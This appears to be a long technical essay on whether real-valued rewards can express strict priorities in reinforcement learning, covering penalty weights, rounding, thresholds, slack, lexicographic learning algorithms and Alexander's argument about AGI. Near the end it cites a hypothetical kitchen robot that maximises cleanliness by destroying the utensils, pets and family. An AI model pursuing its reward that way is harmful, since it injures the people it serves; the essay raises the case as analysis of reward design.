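In environment n of a series (n = 1, 2, 3, ...), the agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or an option worth 1 more that adds a 1/n risk of disaster. The agent chooses safely only if the weight on disaster exceeds roughly n. A weight of a billion works in the first 999 million environments but fails in environment two billion. No single finite weight works in every environment, although each environment has one that is large enough. The lexicographic reward pairs (0, 0) for the safe option, (0, 1) for the gain and (−1, 0) for the disaster work in all of them.

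Skalse and Abate find the same pattern in what they call modal tasks, where the reward depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the task of always being able to return to the starting point. In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. But a door that locks behind the agent in one building may stay open in another, so the list has to change. They prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. They add that writing a separate reward for each environment defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in environments that nobody has fully described.

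Even for a single environment, there may be no finite weight that is large enough if the environment has a continuum of actions. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, delivers x parcels on average and has a probability x² of injuring someone. If avoiding injury takes strict priority, the robot must stand still. With a penalty of w for an injury, it maximises x − wx², so it moves at speed 1/(2w). A penalty of a billion reduces its speed to one two-billionth, but no finite penalty stops it. The derivation fails here because the risks at different speeds can be arbitrarily close together, so there is no smallest gap d.

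### Policies that choose at random

Arbitrarily small gaps also appear in finite MDPs once policies can choose at random. For example, an agent might be able to deliver a parcel slowly, deliver it quickly or injure a worker, with rewards of (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Quick delivery is the best policy under strict priorities, and also under a weighted sum with any positive weight w on the first component. But the two methods can disagree about a random policy that injures the worker with probability p and otherwise delivers quickly. Under strict priorities, a certain slow delivery is better than this policy for every positive p. The random policy's weighted total is 1 − p − wp, which exceeds the slow delivery's total of 0 whenever p is less than 1/(w + 1). With a weight of a billion, the random policy therefore ranks above the slow delivery if its risk of injury is less than about one in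 a billion.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies, including random ones, and consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A single real-valued reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. No weighted sum can do this for strict priorities whenever a lower priority can break a tie.

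Matching the ranking of policies is much harder than matching only the best policy. A reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal by giving 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate prefer the harder standard because training on complex problems rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. Many of these policies are partly random, since agents explore by choosing some actions at random.

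The ranking errors are limited in size, though. Suppose the weighted total favours policy π over policy π′, although π′ is better on the first priority. Then w times the loss in V₁ is at most the gain in V₂, which is at most R, so the loss in V₁ is at most R/w. With R = 1,000,000 and w = 10¹², the agent never accepts an extra risk of more than one in a million. The designer doesn't need to know d to calculate this limit, which also holds for random policies and continuous actions. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose when a single reward approximates several. For the first priority, the loss is at most R/w whenever the second priority's range is finite.

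### Limits that infinite rewards would not remove

Some goals that real-valued rewards can't express, such as a cap on risk, can't be expressed with infinite rewards either. In the example of the main road and the side road, the robot's best choice under the cap was to toss a coin. The main road earns 6 more and costs 1 more, so if a penalty replaces the cap, the robot always takes the main road when the penalty is below 6 per unit of cost and never takes it when the penalty is above 6. At exactly 6, all mixtures of the two roads are equally good, including those that exceed the cap. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

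*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of fixed-length histories. For each, there are tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express. Bowling and colleagues explain one counterexample, in which a single policy is acceptable but another differs from it only in a state that neither reaches. The two policies produce the same histories, so they have the same return whatever number system the rewards come from.

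Reward vectors can express more of these tasks. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that they can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Skalse and Abate describe the acceptable policies in this approach as those that satisfy the constraints of a constrained MDP, so the extra expressiveness comes from thresholds rather than strict priorities.

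Another difficulty is representing caution about the total return. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, which averages 5.5. Ordinary decision theory can represent this preference by giving each additional unit less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards don't allow this adjustment if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both produce the same attitude to risk. An exception is possible in an environment where each state can be reached by only one path, because the state then records everything that has happened.

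### The red and blue buttons

Alexander anticipates the objection that a million units of pleasure are as good as an infinite amount for teaching an agent which button to press. In his counterexample, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 on all others. The environment's state must include the number of blue presses so far, which has no upper limit, so the derivation for finite MDPs doesn't apply.

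Suppose we replace ω with 1,000,000 and don't discount. After the 524,288th blue press, the next prize takes another 524,288 presses. Red would give only 524,288 in that time, so the agent should keep pressing blue. After the 1,048,576th blue press, the next prize takes another 1,048,576 presses. Red would give more than 1,000,000 in that time, so the agent should switch to red permanently.

If one agent presses only blue and another presses only red, the first is ahead for a long time. By press 16,777,216 it has collected 25 prizes, worth 25 million. The second agent passes this total after 25 million presses and stays ahead. The next blue prize comes at press 33,554,432 and brings the first agent's total to only 26 million.

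With prizes of ω, an agent that switches to red for good falls infinitely far behind one that keeps pressing blue. But without discounting, even infinite prizes leave some choices unranked. Compared with an agent that only presses blue, one that presses red once and then blue forever is ω behind at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but 1 ahead at all other steps, so neither stays ahead.

Discounting settles that comparison, since delaying every infinite prize by one step reduces the return by an infinite amount. But it also makes a large finite prize a much worse substitute for an infinite one. With γ = 0.99, pressing red forever is worth 100, so a prize of 1,000,000 is worth waiting for only if it takes at most about 917 presses. After press 512, the next prize is 512 presses away and its discounted value is about 5,900, so the agent waits. After press 1,024, the next prize's discounted value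 is only about 34, so the agent gives up. Making the prize a thousand times larger extends the longest acceptable wait by only about 690 presses.

### Prizes that grow with the wait

Alexander considers a reply in which the prize grows, so that blue press 2ʲ pays 1,000,000 × 2ʲ. Without discounting, this works because after any prize, the agent can average two million per press by pressing blue until the next one, which is always better than pressing red.

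He objects that this hard-codes the correct actions into the reward. That is possible here because we understand the environment completely, but he expects such careful engineering to become intractable in the complicated environments where general intelligence would be useful. This is a reasonable worry about design, but if a growing prize produces the right behaviour, the task does have a real-valued reward. The buttons therefore rule out only replacing ω with the same finite number every time.

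The designer may not need to know when the prizes come. Suppose each prize pays 2 for every blue press since the last prize. Blue then averages 2 per press over every completed wait, so the designer only needs to know that red never pays more than 1. But this rule can distort other choices. If a second blue button gave a prize on every tenth press, an agent with infinite rewards would prefer it to the first, whose prizes become rarer and rarer. Under the rule, both buttons average 2 per press, so an agent has no reason to prefer the second.

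With discounting, the growing prize that Alexander describes also eventually fails to keep the agent pressing blue. With γ = 0.99, the agent waits for the prize at press 2,048, but the next prize is worth only about 5 after discounting. The prize doubles each time, while the discount on it becomes exponentially more severe. The prize must therefore also grow exponentially with the wait to keep the agent pressing blue. A prize of 1,000/0.99ᵏ after a wait of k presses is always worth about 1,010 when the wait begins, ten times as much as pressing red forever.

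### Rounding

Such prizes soon become too large for double precision, the usual 64-bit format for real numbers, which has a maximum of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. The prize for a wait of 65,536 presses fits, but the next one, for 131,072 presses, is about 10⁵⁷⁵.

A large finite reward can cause rounding errors. Double precision keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores 10¹⁶ + 1 as 10¹⁶. If the reward is −10¹⁶ for an injury and 1 for a parcel, a run with one injury and one parcel gets the same total as a run with one injury and no parcels. The weight on the first priority must therefore be large enough that the second can't override it, but small enough that rounding doesn't erase the second.

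Sometimes no weight avoids both problems. If d is 10⁻¹² and R is 1,000,000, the weight must exceed 10¹⁸. Consecutive double-precision numbers of that size are 128 apart, so adding 50 parcels to such a total has no effect. Neural networks often use 32-bit numbers, which are 64 apart near a billion. Even with the weight from the first example, where d was 0.001, rounding could then erase a difference of ten parcels.

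Very large penalties can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found this in 2023 experiments on a small grid with a lava pit, where small penalties led to unsafe behaviour. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although in theory any larger one is just as good. Storing the two priorities as separate numbers avoids the rounding problem, because a large value in one entry doesn't reduce the precision of the other.

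## Whether agents can learn from strict priorities

Storing each priority as a separate number solves the rounding problem, but an agent must usually estimate those numbers from noisy experience, which is a harder problem. Under strict priorities, the second number matters only when two options have exactly equal first numbers, and estimates of equal values almost never match. Most learning algorithms therefore treat small differences as ties. This can work in practice, but the agent then no longer follows a strict order of priorities.

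### Noise between equal actions

Suppose a warehouse robot's first priority is to deliver a fragile parcel intact and its second is to save energy. Two routes each keep the parcel intact exactly half the time, but one uses ten times as much energy. After a million trips on each route, the robot might estimate their success rates at 0.5003 and 0.4997. It then takes the route with the higher estimate, even if it is the one that uses more energy.

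However many trips the robot makes, it is as likely to prefer the wasteful route as the efficient one. The two estimates typically differ by about 0.0007 after a million trips per route and by 0.00007 after 100 million, but chance still determines which is higher. The probability that they are exactly equal is about one in 1,800 after a million trips, and it keeps falling with more trips.

With a single real-valued reward, an agent that misjudges which of two nearly equal returns is larger loses almost nothing, because the return already includes the energy. Under strict priorities, a tiny error in the first entry can make the agent give up any amount of the second. Value iteration had the same problem with infinitesimal rewards, because its real-valued error kept shrinking but always outweighed the infinitesimal advantage of the better room.

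### Thresholds

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed an early remedy in 1998, which Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. The designer sets a threshold for every priority except the last, and the algorithm clips any estimate above its threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, the robot records both 0.5003 and 0.4997 as 0.45. The routes now tie exactly, so it takes the efficient one. With a threshold of 0.6, clipping changes neither estimate, so the robot's choice again depends on noise.

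The designer therefore needs some idea of what the agent can achieve. A low threshold also makes the agent indifferent to everything above it. With a threshold of 0.45, the robot would let its success rate fall from 0.99 to 0.46 to save a little energy.

Thresholds cause another problem when rewards arrive over several steps. Suppose the robot must deliver at least three parcels and, subject to that, save energy. At a junction, it can deliver one more parcel using little energy or three more using a lot. If it has already delivered two, it should deliver one more, but if it has delivered none, it needs to deliver three. An algorithm that estimates only future rewards gives the options values of 1 and 3 in both cases, so the robot always chooses to deliver three more.

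Including the number of parcels already delivered in the state would fix this example. Ordinary algorithms use the Bellman equation to calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow it, but the equation does not hold without such information. Tercan and Prabhu also found that threshold-based learning fails on a common kind of task, in which the first priority is to reach a goal and the others concern the path taken.

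### Slack

Slack is the permitted loss from the best achievable value. It might allow a journey up to 20% longer than the fastest, whereas an absolute threshold might require one of at most 30 minutes. Wray and colleagues used slack in an algorithm called lexicographic value iteration, which calculates the best value for the first priority, keeps every action within the slack of that value, and then optimises the second priority using only those actions. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) uses the same layer-by-layer method, with a small slack for near ties.

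Besides handling noise, slack allows trade-offs that a strict order rules out. Wray and colleagues consider a strict order too rigid for some problems because it forbids even a minimal risk in return for a large reduction in cost. Slack permits losses up to a fixed limit, regardless of the size of the gain. With a slack of 0.01, the robot would give up 0.009 of its success rate for the smallest energy saving, but it would not give up 0.011 for any saving. With a finite penalty for broken parcels, a larger loss would require a proportionally larger saving.

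Small losses at each step can also add up. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that giving up at most δ per step can reduce the discounted return by up to δ/(1 − γ). For example, suppose γ is 0.99 and one action gives a first-priority reward of 0.01 at every step while another gives 0. Always taking the rewarded action gives a return of 1. But with a slack of δ = 0.01, the two actions count as tied. If the other action is better for the second priority, the agent takes it every time and its first-priority return is 0.

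To limit the total loss to 0.01, the slack at each step would have to be 0.0001. Tercan and Prabhu report that Wray and colleagues can guarantee the intended policy only with slacks that are generally too small to express the trade-offs users want.

### Ties that do not carry over

Slack also breaks transitivity. Suppose three routes have the following values, and the robot treats success rates within 0.01 of each other as tied:

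| Route | Success rate | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1 |
| B | 0.492 | 2 |
| C | 0.484 | 3 |

A and B tie on success, so the robot prefers B, which saves more energy. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But the success rates of A and C differ by 0.016, so it prefers A to C, and its pairwise preferences form a cycle.

Lexicographic value iteration avoids the cycle by comparing every action with the best one available. It keeps A and B, removes C and then chooses B. But if roadworks close A, B becomes the safest route and C is within 0.01 of it, so the robot chooses C. Closing a route the robot would not have taken changes its choice between the other two, which can also happen with the Borda score.

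Thresholds preserve transitivity, because the clipped values are still ordered lexicographically, but they violate independence. Suppose the success threshold is 0.5, option X has values (1, 0) and option Y has values (0.5, 1). Both meet the threshold, so Y is better. Replacing each option with an even chance of that option or (0, 0) changes the values to (0.5, 0) for X and (0.25, 0.5) for Y. Only X now meets the threshold, so the preference reverses.

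### Learning the values

Skalse and colleagues adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from taking each action in each state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Their version keeps a separate estimate Qᵢ for each priority i. After taking action a in state s, receiving the reward rᵢ and reaching state s′, the agent updates its estimate to

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α(rᵢ + γᵢ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)).

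The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The maximum covers only actions a′ within a tolerance τ of the best on every higher priority. Without this restriction, the robot's energy estimates would include future savings from breaking parcels, which the robot won't do.

The agent uses the same filter to choose actions. It removes those whose estimated value for the first priority is more than τ below the best, then repeats this with the remaining actions for each lower priority. It picks at random from the actions that remain, and occasionally tries any action at random to keep exploring. According to Skalse and colleagues, the 1998 algorithm is the special case where τ is zero.

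They prove that the agent's policy converges to a lexicographically optimal one under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
- The learning rates for each action in each state add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions in the same state, on any priority.

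The condition on learning rates requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often and to make its updates small enough for the noise to average out.

If two actions tie exactly, their difference is 0 and no tolerance can satisfy the condition as stated. The condition therefore excludes the cases in which the second priority matters. The proof still works if the condition applies only to nonzero differences. Once the estimates are accurate enough, a tolerance below the smallest nonzero difference keeps all true ties and removes everything else.

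But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the agent doesn't know that difference in advance. A designer who replaces an infinite penalty with a finite one needs similar information, because the penalty must be large enough for the smallest difference in risk between policies. With strict priorities, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but learning still requires knowing how small a difference can matter.

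The tolerance could instead shrink during learning. It must shrink more slowly than the errors in the estimates, or the agent will start to treat true ties as differences. The agent should then eventually separate ties from differences, but this can take a long time. A tolerance of 1/n^(1/4) after n trips on each route shrinks slowly enough, but the robot would need a trillion trips on each route to detect a difference of 0.001 in success rate. A faster schedule would help, but with success rates near one half, the noise is at least as large as that difference until the robot has made about 500,000 trips on each route.

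With any fixed tolerance τ, Skalse and colleagues can still guarantee that the eventual loss on each of the first two priorities is at most τ/(1 − γ), but they have no such guarantee for the third. The agent may choose an action that is slightly worse on the first priority because it looks better on the second, and nothing limits how bad that action is on the third.

### Adjusting the policy directly

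Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the parameters of a policy, such as those of a neural network, in the direction that most improves the expected return. Skalse and colleagues' algorithm first improves the policy on the first priority. It then improves the policy on the second while penalising any fall of more than τ below the first-priority level already reached. The penalty's weight increases when the policy is below this limit and decreases when the policy is above it. Each update therefore uses a weighted sum of the priorities, with weights that change during training.

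If the underlying algorithm finds a local optimum with one reward, the lexicographic version finds a local lexicographic optimum with several. How accurately it does so depends on what the neural networks can represent. The proof requires bounded rewards, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and a learning rate for each lower priority that becomes ever smaller relative to the rate for the priority above it. A local optimum can still be poor. If the policy settles at a 90% chance of safety when 99% is possible, the algorithm may optimise the second priority while keeping safety at 90%.

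*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares directions of improvement. Suppose the policy has two parameters, the first priority improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the second in the direction (−1, 1). Following the second direction would harm the first priority, so the algorithm removes the harmful part and moves in the direction (0, 1). This improves the second priority and leaves the first unchanged, at least for very small steps.

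Noise harms learning less here than when the agent compares values. If all nearby policies tie on the first priority, the estimated direction of improvement for that priority is pure noise. But removing a random direction from an update to thousands of parameters usually changes the update very little, so the agent can still learn the second priority.

If the two priorities require exactly opposite updates, however, no update is possible and learning stops. Qiu and colleagues therefore choose a random number N before each update and consider only the N highest priorities. If no update is possible, they drop the lowest of these and try again. This procedure also ensures that training sometimes improves the first priority alone.

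The theorem guarantees convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum, but only if the step size stays below a limit proportional to the smallest improvement on any priority. In the example above, the first priority doesn't improve, so the limit is 0 and the guarantee doesn't cover any actual step.

### Experiments before 2025

Early tests mostly involved driving. Wray and colleagues tested lexicographic value iteration on a semi-autonomous driving problem. *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extended it to agents that can't observe the whole state, using road data from ten cities. Zhang and colleagues later applied lexicographic deep learning to urban driving. Tercan and Prabhu explain that Zhang's method defines slack by the probabilities of actions instead of their estimated values.

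Hahn and colleagues (2021) studied prioritised logical objectives, which can set requirements for endless runs, such as always avoiding one room and returning to another infinitely often. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Hahn and colleagues construct an MDP with a single objective, so ordinary learning algorithms can solve a problem originally stated with strict priorities.

Skalse and colleagues compared three of their algorithms with three designed for constrained problems, running each ten times in each environment. When a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a safe region, their value-based algorithm earned the most reward of the safer methods, about as much as ordinary algorithms that ignored safety. On a grid with unsafe squares and a 10% chance of a random move at each step, the value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward. Their two policy-gradient algorithms earned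 the most reward on the grid and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods. The constrained methods had a different goal, which was to keep safety penalties within set limits rather than minimise them.

At a busy road intersection, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as random driving but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it offers little reassurance to a designer whose first priority is safety.

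### Experiments since 2025

Qiu and colleagues tested their algorithm, LPPG-PPO, on a simulated map where an agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. They compared it with the policy-gradient algorithms of Tercan and Prabhu (LPA) and Skalse and colleagues (LPPO), and with a version of their own that always considered every priority. Each algorithm trained for a million steps in each of ten runs. These are the average scores with two goals, where higher is better:

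| Algorithm | Boundary | Obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-PPO, all priorities | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-PPO | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

By the researchers' criteria, only the full version of LPPG-PPO completed all four tasks, and it also did so when they swapped the goals' priorities. With a single goal, it was the only algorithm that avoided the obstacle. The others went through the obstacle, which earned them more reward for the goal.

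Yet a strict comparison of average scores would rank LPPG-PPO last in the table, because its boundary score of 96 is the lowest. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to exploration noise and count the boundary task as completed, so even the evaluation of a strict-priority agent relies on a tolerance. They say LPA and LPPO failed partly because thresholds and other settings are hard to choose, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

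The paper compared LPPG-PPO with an ordinary weighted reward only on a simulated humanoid, in five runs of seven million steps. The priorities, in order, were to stay upright, move forward and use little force. The algorithm with the weighted reward scored slightly higher on staying upright, 571 against 543, but results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance. LPPG-PPO scored higher on moving forward, 108 against 62, and had a lower penalty for force, 16 against 27. It balanced the three goals differently, but the experiment gives no evidence that strict priorities protect the first priority better than a weighted sum does.

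*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that gives following norms strict priority over ordinary reward. The agent keeps separate estimates for norm violations and reward, and chooses actions that minimise expected violations before it considers reward.

Some rewards described as lexicographic are not. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a program to generate scientific ideas and scores them on five primary and four secondary criteria, each worth 0 or 1. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward counts only the primary criteria. Otherwise, the reward counts all nine. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore gets 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria gets 5. Giving 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would rank individual ideas in lexicographic order using a single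 real number.

A search found no learning experiments with hyperreal, infinitesimal or other non-Archimedean rewards, although the search terms did not include surreal or Laurent-series rewards. The experiments with reward vectors are the closest substitute, since a two-entry vector can represent the same priorities as a two-term Laurent-series reward.

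## What real-valued rewards imply for general intelligence

Alexander argues that because real numbers cannot accurately score some tasks, reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with intelligence at least as broad as a person's. His argument also requires that an agent can attempt only the kinds of task that its training rewards could express. This is probably false, because rewards of 0 and 1 can train an agent to reason about infinite quantities.

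### Two claims about sufficiency

One argument that reward is sufficient for intelligence combines the reward hypothesis with McCarthy's definition of intelligence in terms of achieving goals. Bowling and colleagues call this "a sort of sufficiency" for the study of reinforcement learning. The argument fails if rewards cannot express even one goal, and real-valued rewards cannot express a strict priority that must hold in every environment. But reinforcement learning could still lead to general intelligence even if this argument fails.

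Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Reward is enough* that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence arise because an agent needs them to maximise its reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where things are and persuade young children to make less mess. The abilities come from the demands of a complicated environment, so many different rewards should produce them. They conjecture that an agent that learns well enough by trial and error in a rich environment would become generally intelligent.

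This conjecture requires only that one suitable reward exist, whereas the reward hypothesis is about every goal, and Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A goal that real-valued rewards can't express is therefore not a counterexample to the conjecture. To refute it, Alexander would have to show that no real-valued reward, in any environment, leads to general intelligence.

The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go with a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Researchers had previously treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them all by trying to win, and discovered new opening sequences. The same method worked for chess and shogi. These games are far simpler than the real world, so it remains a conjecture that this approach could produce general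 intelligence.

### The missing premise

Alexander's argument has four premises:

1. Some tasks, such as writing the strongest possible mathematical theory, have a non-Archimedean structure.
2. Real-valued rewards can't score such tasks accurately.
3. An AGI could understand these tasks and at least attempt them.
4. An agent trained with real-valued rewards could not.

Alexander argues for the first three premises but never states the fourth, which his conclusion needs. In the abstract of his February 2020 preprint, he says that traditional reinforcement learning "cannot lead to AGI", while in the published abstract he says it probably will not. The new wording is more cautious, but the argument is otherwise the same and still lacks the fourth premise. He also cautions that richer rewards might not be enough, since there may be other obstacles, such as reinforcement learning's use of real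 numbers for probabilities.

The third premise is easy to accept because Alexander doesn't require an AGI to do well at the task. But this weak requirement also makes the fourth premise hard to believe. People often attempt tasks nobody has ever rewarded them for, and an agent might do the same.

### What rewards of 0 and 1 can teach

Rewards change an agent's policy during training, but they don't limit the subjects the policy can deal with. The agent also receives observations, which can include anything someone can write down.

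Suppose a designer trains an agent to write proofs in set theory. A program checks each proof and gives a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Some of the theorems are about transfinite ordinals, for instance that 1 + ω = ω or that no sequence of ordinals decreases forever. To earn rewards for proving these theorems, the agent must learn to reason about infinite quantities. It could also earn a reward by proving that the theory y at the top of Alexander's chain is stronger than x₁₀₀₀. It would then know which to write if someone asked for the stronger theory.

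Knowing which theory is stronger doesn't give the agent the goal of writing it, but rewards of 0 and 1 can also teach goals. A training environment could show the agent two options with written values, such as a guaranteed 10 and a 1% chance of ω, and give a reward of 1 if it picks the better option. An agent that learns the rule, instead of memorising the answers, will also choose correctly between values it has never seen, such as ω² and 7ω. It treats some options as infinitely better than others, although it has never received a reward above 1. It also doesn't have to recognise ties between noisy estimates, because it is given the exact values.

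Alexander might object, as he does about the red and blue buttons, that the designer is hard-coding the correct actions. The designer needs to know the right answer to each training example, but not to the problems the agent faces later. The agent may fail to learn the rule, but an agent with infinite rewards can also fail to generalise from its training.

Natural selection offers a rough parallel to reinforcement learning, although it selects among individuals instead of rewarding one individual after each action. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that evolution optimises a single objective, reproductive fitness, but has produced animals with many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the desire for company. An animal's number of descendants is always finite, yet selection for descendants eventually produced people who can understand infinite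 quantities, such as transfinite ordinals.

### When understanding doesn't help

Alexander's best reply is that in a non-Archimedean task, real-valued rewards would mislead an agent however well it understood the task. For example, if the blue button's prize is 1,000,000 instead of ω, an agent that understands the schedule will eventually switch to red. Greater intelligence can make the problem worse, because an agent too simple to work this out might keep pressing blue, as the designer wanted.

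This is a good reason for a designer to choose a different reward, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks general intelligence. The agent that switches to red has understood the environment and acted sensibly given its rewards. Under the third premise, an AGI only has to understand and attempt the task.

The third premise is much less obviously true if we instead read it as requiring an AGI to value some outcomes infinitely more than others. People are the usual standard for general intelligence, and no finite record of their choices can show that they value one thing infinitely more than another. The argument is convincing only if "attempt" has a weak meaning in the third premise and a strong one in the fourth.

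Alexander's reply does support the narrower claim that an agent trained to write theories using only real-valued scores of their strength would learn slowly at best, because the scores of later theories must become almost equal. But an agent with broader training could work out which of two theories is stronger without relying on those scores, by proving that one implies the consistency of the other.

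### Evidence from trained systems

AlphaZero learned entirely from bounded real-valued rewards, but a game of Go has only a few possible results, so AlphaZero can't test Alexander's claim about non-Archimedean tasks. Language models seem to be a better test, since ordinary chatbots can explain why ω + 1 is greater than ω, but they are not products of reinforcement learning alone. *Position* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, and only then use reinforcement learning.

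This makes a language model's success in mathematics hard to interpret. Suppose a model that received rewards of 0 and 1 in its second stage of training writes a correct proof of a new theorem about ordinals. The proof would show that training with bounded rewards is compatible with advanced reasoning about infinite quantities. It wouldn't show that the rewards taught the model to reason this way, because the model had already learned from books and articles about ordinals.

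The first stage of training also uses a real-valued score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If real-valued training scores prevented a system from understanding infinite quantities, these scores should too. Language models are therefore evidence against a version of the fourth premise that covers all real-valued training scores, but not against a version restricted to reinforcement learning.

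The restricted test is hard to run because it requires training a language model by reinforcement learning alone, which Han and colleagues consider infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. If only one ten-token answer earned a reward, a model that chose tokens at random would need about 10⁴⁶ attempts on average to find it. An infinite reward wouldn't help, because the model would still have to find the answer before it could learn from the reward.

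Han and colleagues nevertheless suspect that learning from human examples first can limit a system. They compared two ways of training agents to play Go on a 9-by-9 board. One agent used reinforcement learning from the start. The other first imitated expert players, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier play. The first agent won 66% of games against the second when the penalty was small and 92% when it was larger. The researchers say both methods could reach the same best policy with unlimited training and no penalty.

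They also showed six language models the rules of two obscure programming languages, with some examples, and gave them simple tasks in each. The models averaged 12% accuracy in one language and 29% in the other. The best performer was o1, which had received extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All six models date from 2024, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The result for o1 suggests that reinforcement learning helps with unfamiliar problems, but o1 may have differed from the other models in other ways.

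### Replies to *Reward is enough*

Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation and basic language use. They argue that it can't account for others, because intelligent agents must balance several objectives. Designers often add the objectives together with fixed weights, but this can rule out good compromises. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the first two policies always scores 5 or more, while the third scores 4. An agent that maximises the weighted sum will therefore never choose the third, even if the designer wants some of both objectives on every run.

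The weighted sum causes this problem, not the use of real numbers. The designer could wait until the end of the run and give the agent the smaller of the two totals as a single reward. The policies would then receive 0, 0 and 4, and the agent would choose the third. Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic order, which no real-valued utility can represent in general. This example is their closest to Alexander's argument.

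Separate rewards also help an agent adapt when priorities change. Suppose a robot's reward is the number of parcels it delivers minus the units of energy it uses. A reward of 10 could mean 12 parcels and 2 units of energy, or 30 parcels and 20 units. If energy then counts double, the first result is worth 8 and the second −10. To recalculate these values, the agent needs a record of parcels and energy, not just the total reward. This practical advantage comes from having more information, not from allowing infinite rewards, and the agent could get the same information from its observations.

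Vamplew and colleagues add that even if scalar rewards could produce AGI, relying on them would create an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, illustrates such a risk with the kitchen robot, which could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. He concludes that a person has to tell the robot in advance what it must never do, since it can't safely learn this by trial and error. His example is a strong objection to the choice of reward, but it doesn't count against the claim that maximising reward produces intelligence, because a robot that carried out such a plan might be highly intelligent.

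Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise the reward hypothesis for other reasons in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a designer who writes a reward function accepts all five axioms in the theorem by Bowling and colleagues, perhaps without noticing. Completeness rules out goals that involve incomparable values, and some philosophers believe that happiness and justice are incomparable. Independence rules out some common attitudes to risk, such as those in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires the preference to stay the same.

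Infinite rewards wouldn't solve either problem, because surreal utilities and lexicographic reward vectors still require completeness and independence. Abel and colleagues instead recommend considering other ways to describe goals, including constraints and logical conditions. Despite the limits of scalar rewards, they call reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete framework for the science of intelligent agents.

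### Converting agents between frameworks

*Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, defines reward as a scalar but doesn't say which numbers are allowed, as Alexander and Pedersen (2021) point out in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*. A surreal number is also a single quantity, so the thesis of *Reward is enough* could be right even if real-valued rewards were inadequate. Alexander and Pedersen therefore ask when the choice of reward numbers, or any other detail of the framework, matters.

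To use agents built for one framework in another framework's environments, a laboratory must convert each agent π into an agent π′ that can run there. The criterion also requires converting each new environment μ into an environment μ′ in which the original agents can run. The conversion is faithful if, for any two agents π and ρ and any new environment μ, π′ earns less than ρ′ in μ exactly when π earns less than ρ in μ′. To rule out trivial conversions, performance must also vary between at least two agents and between at least two environments.

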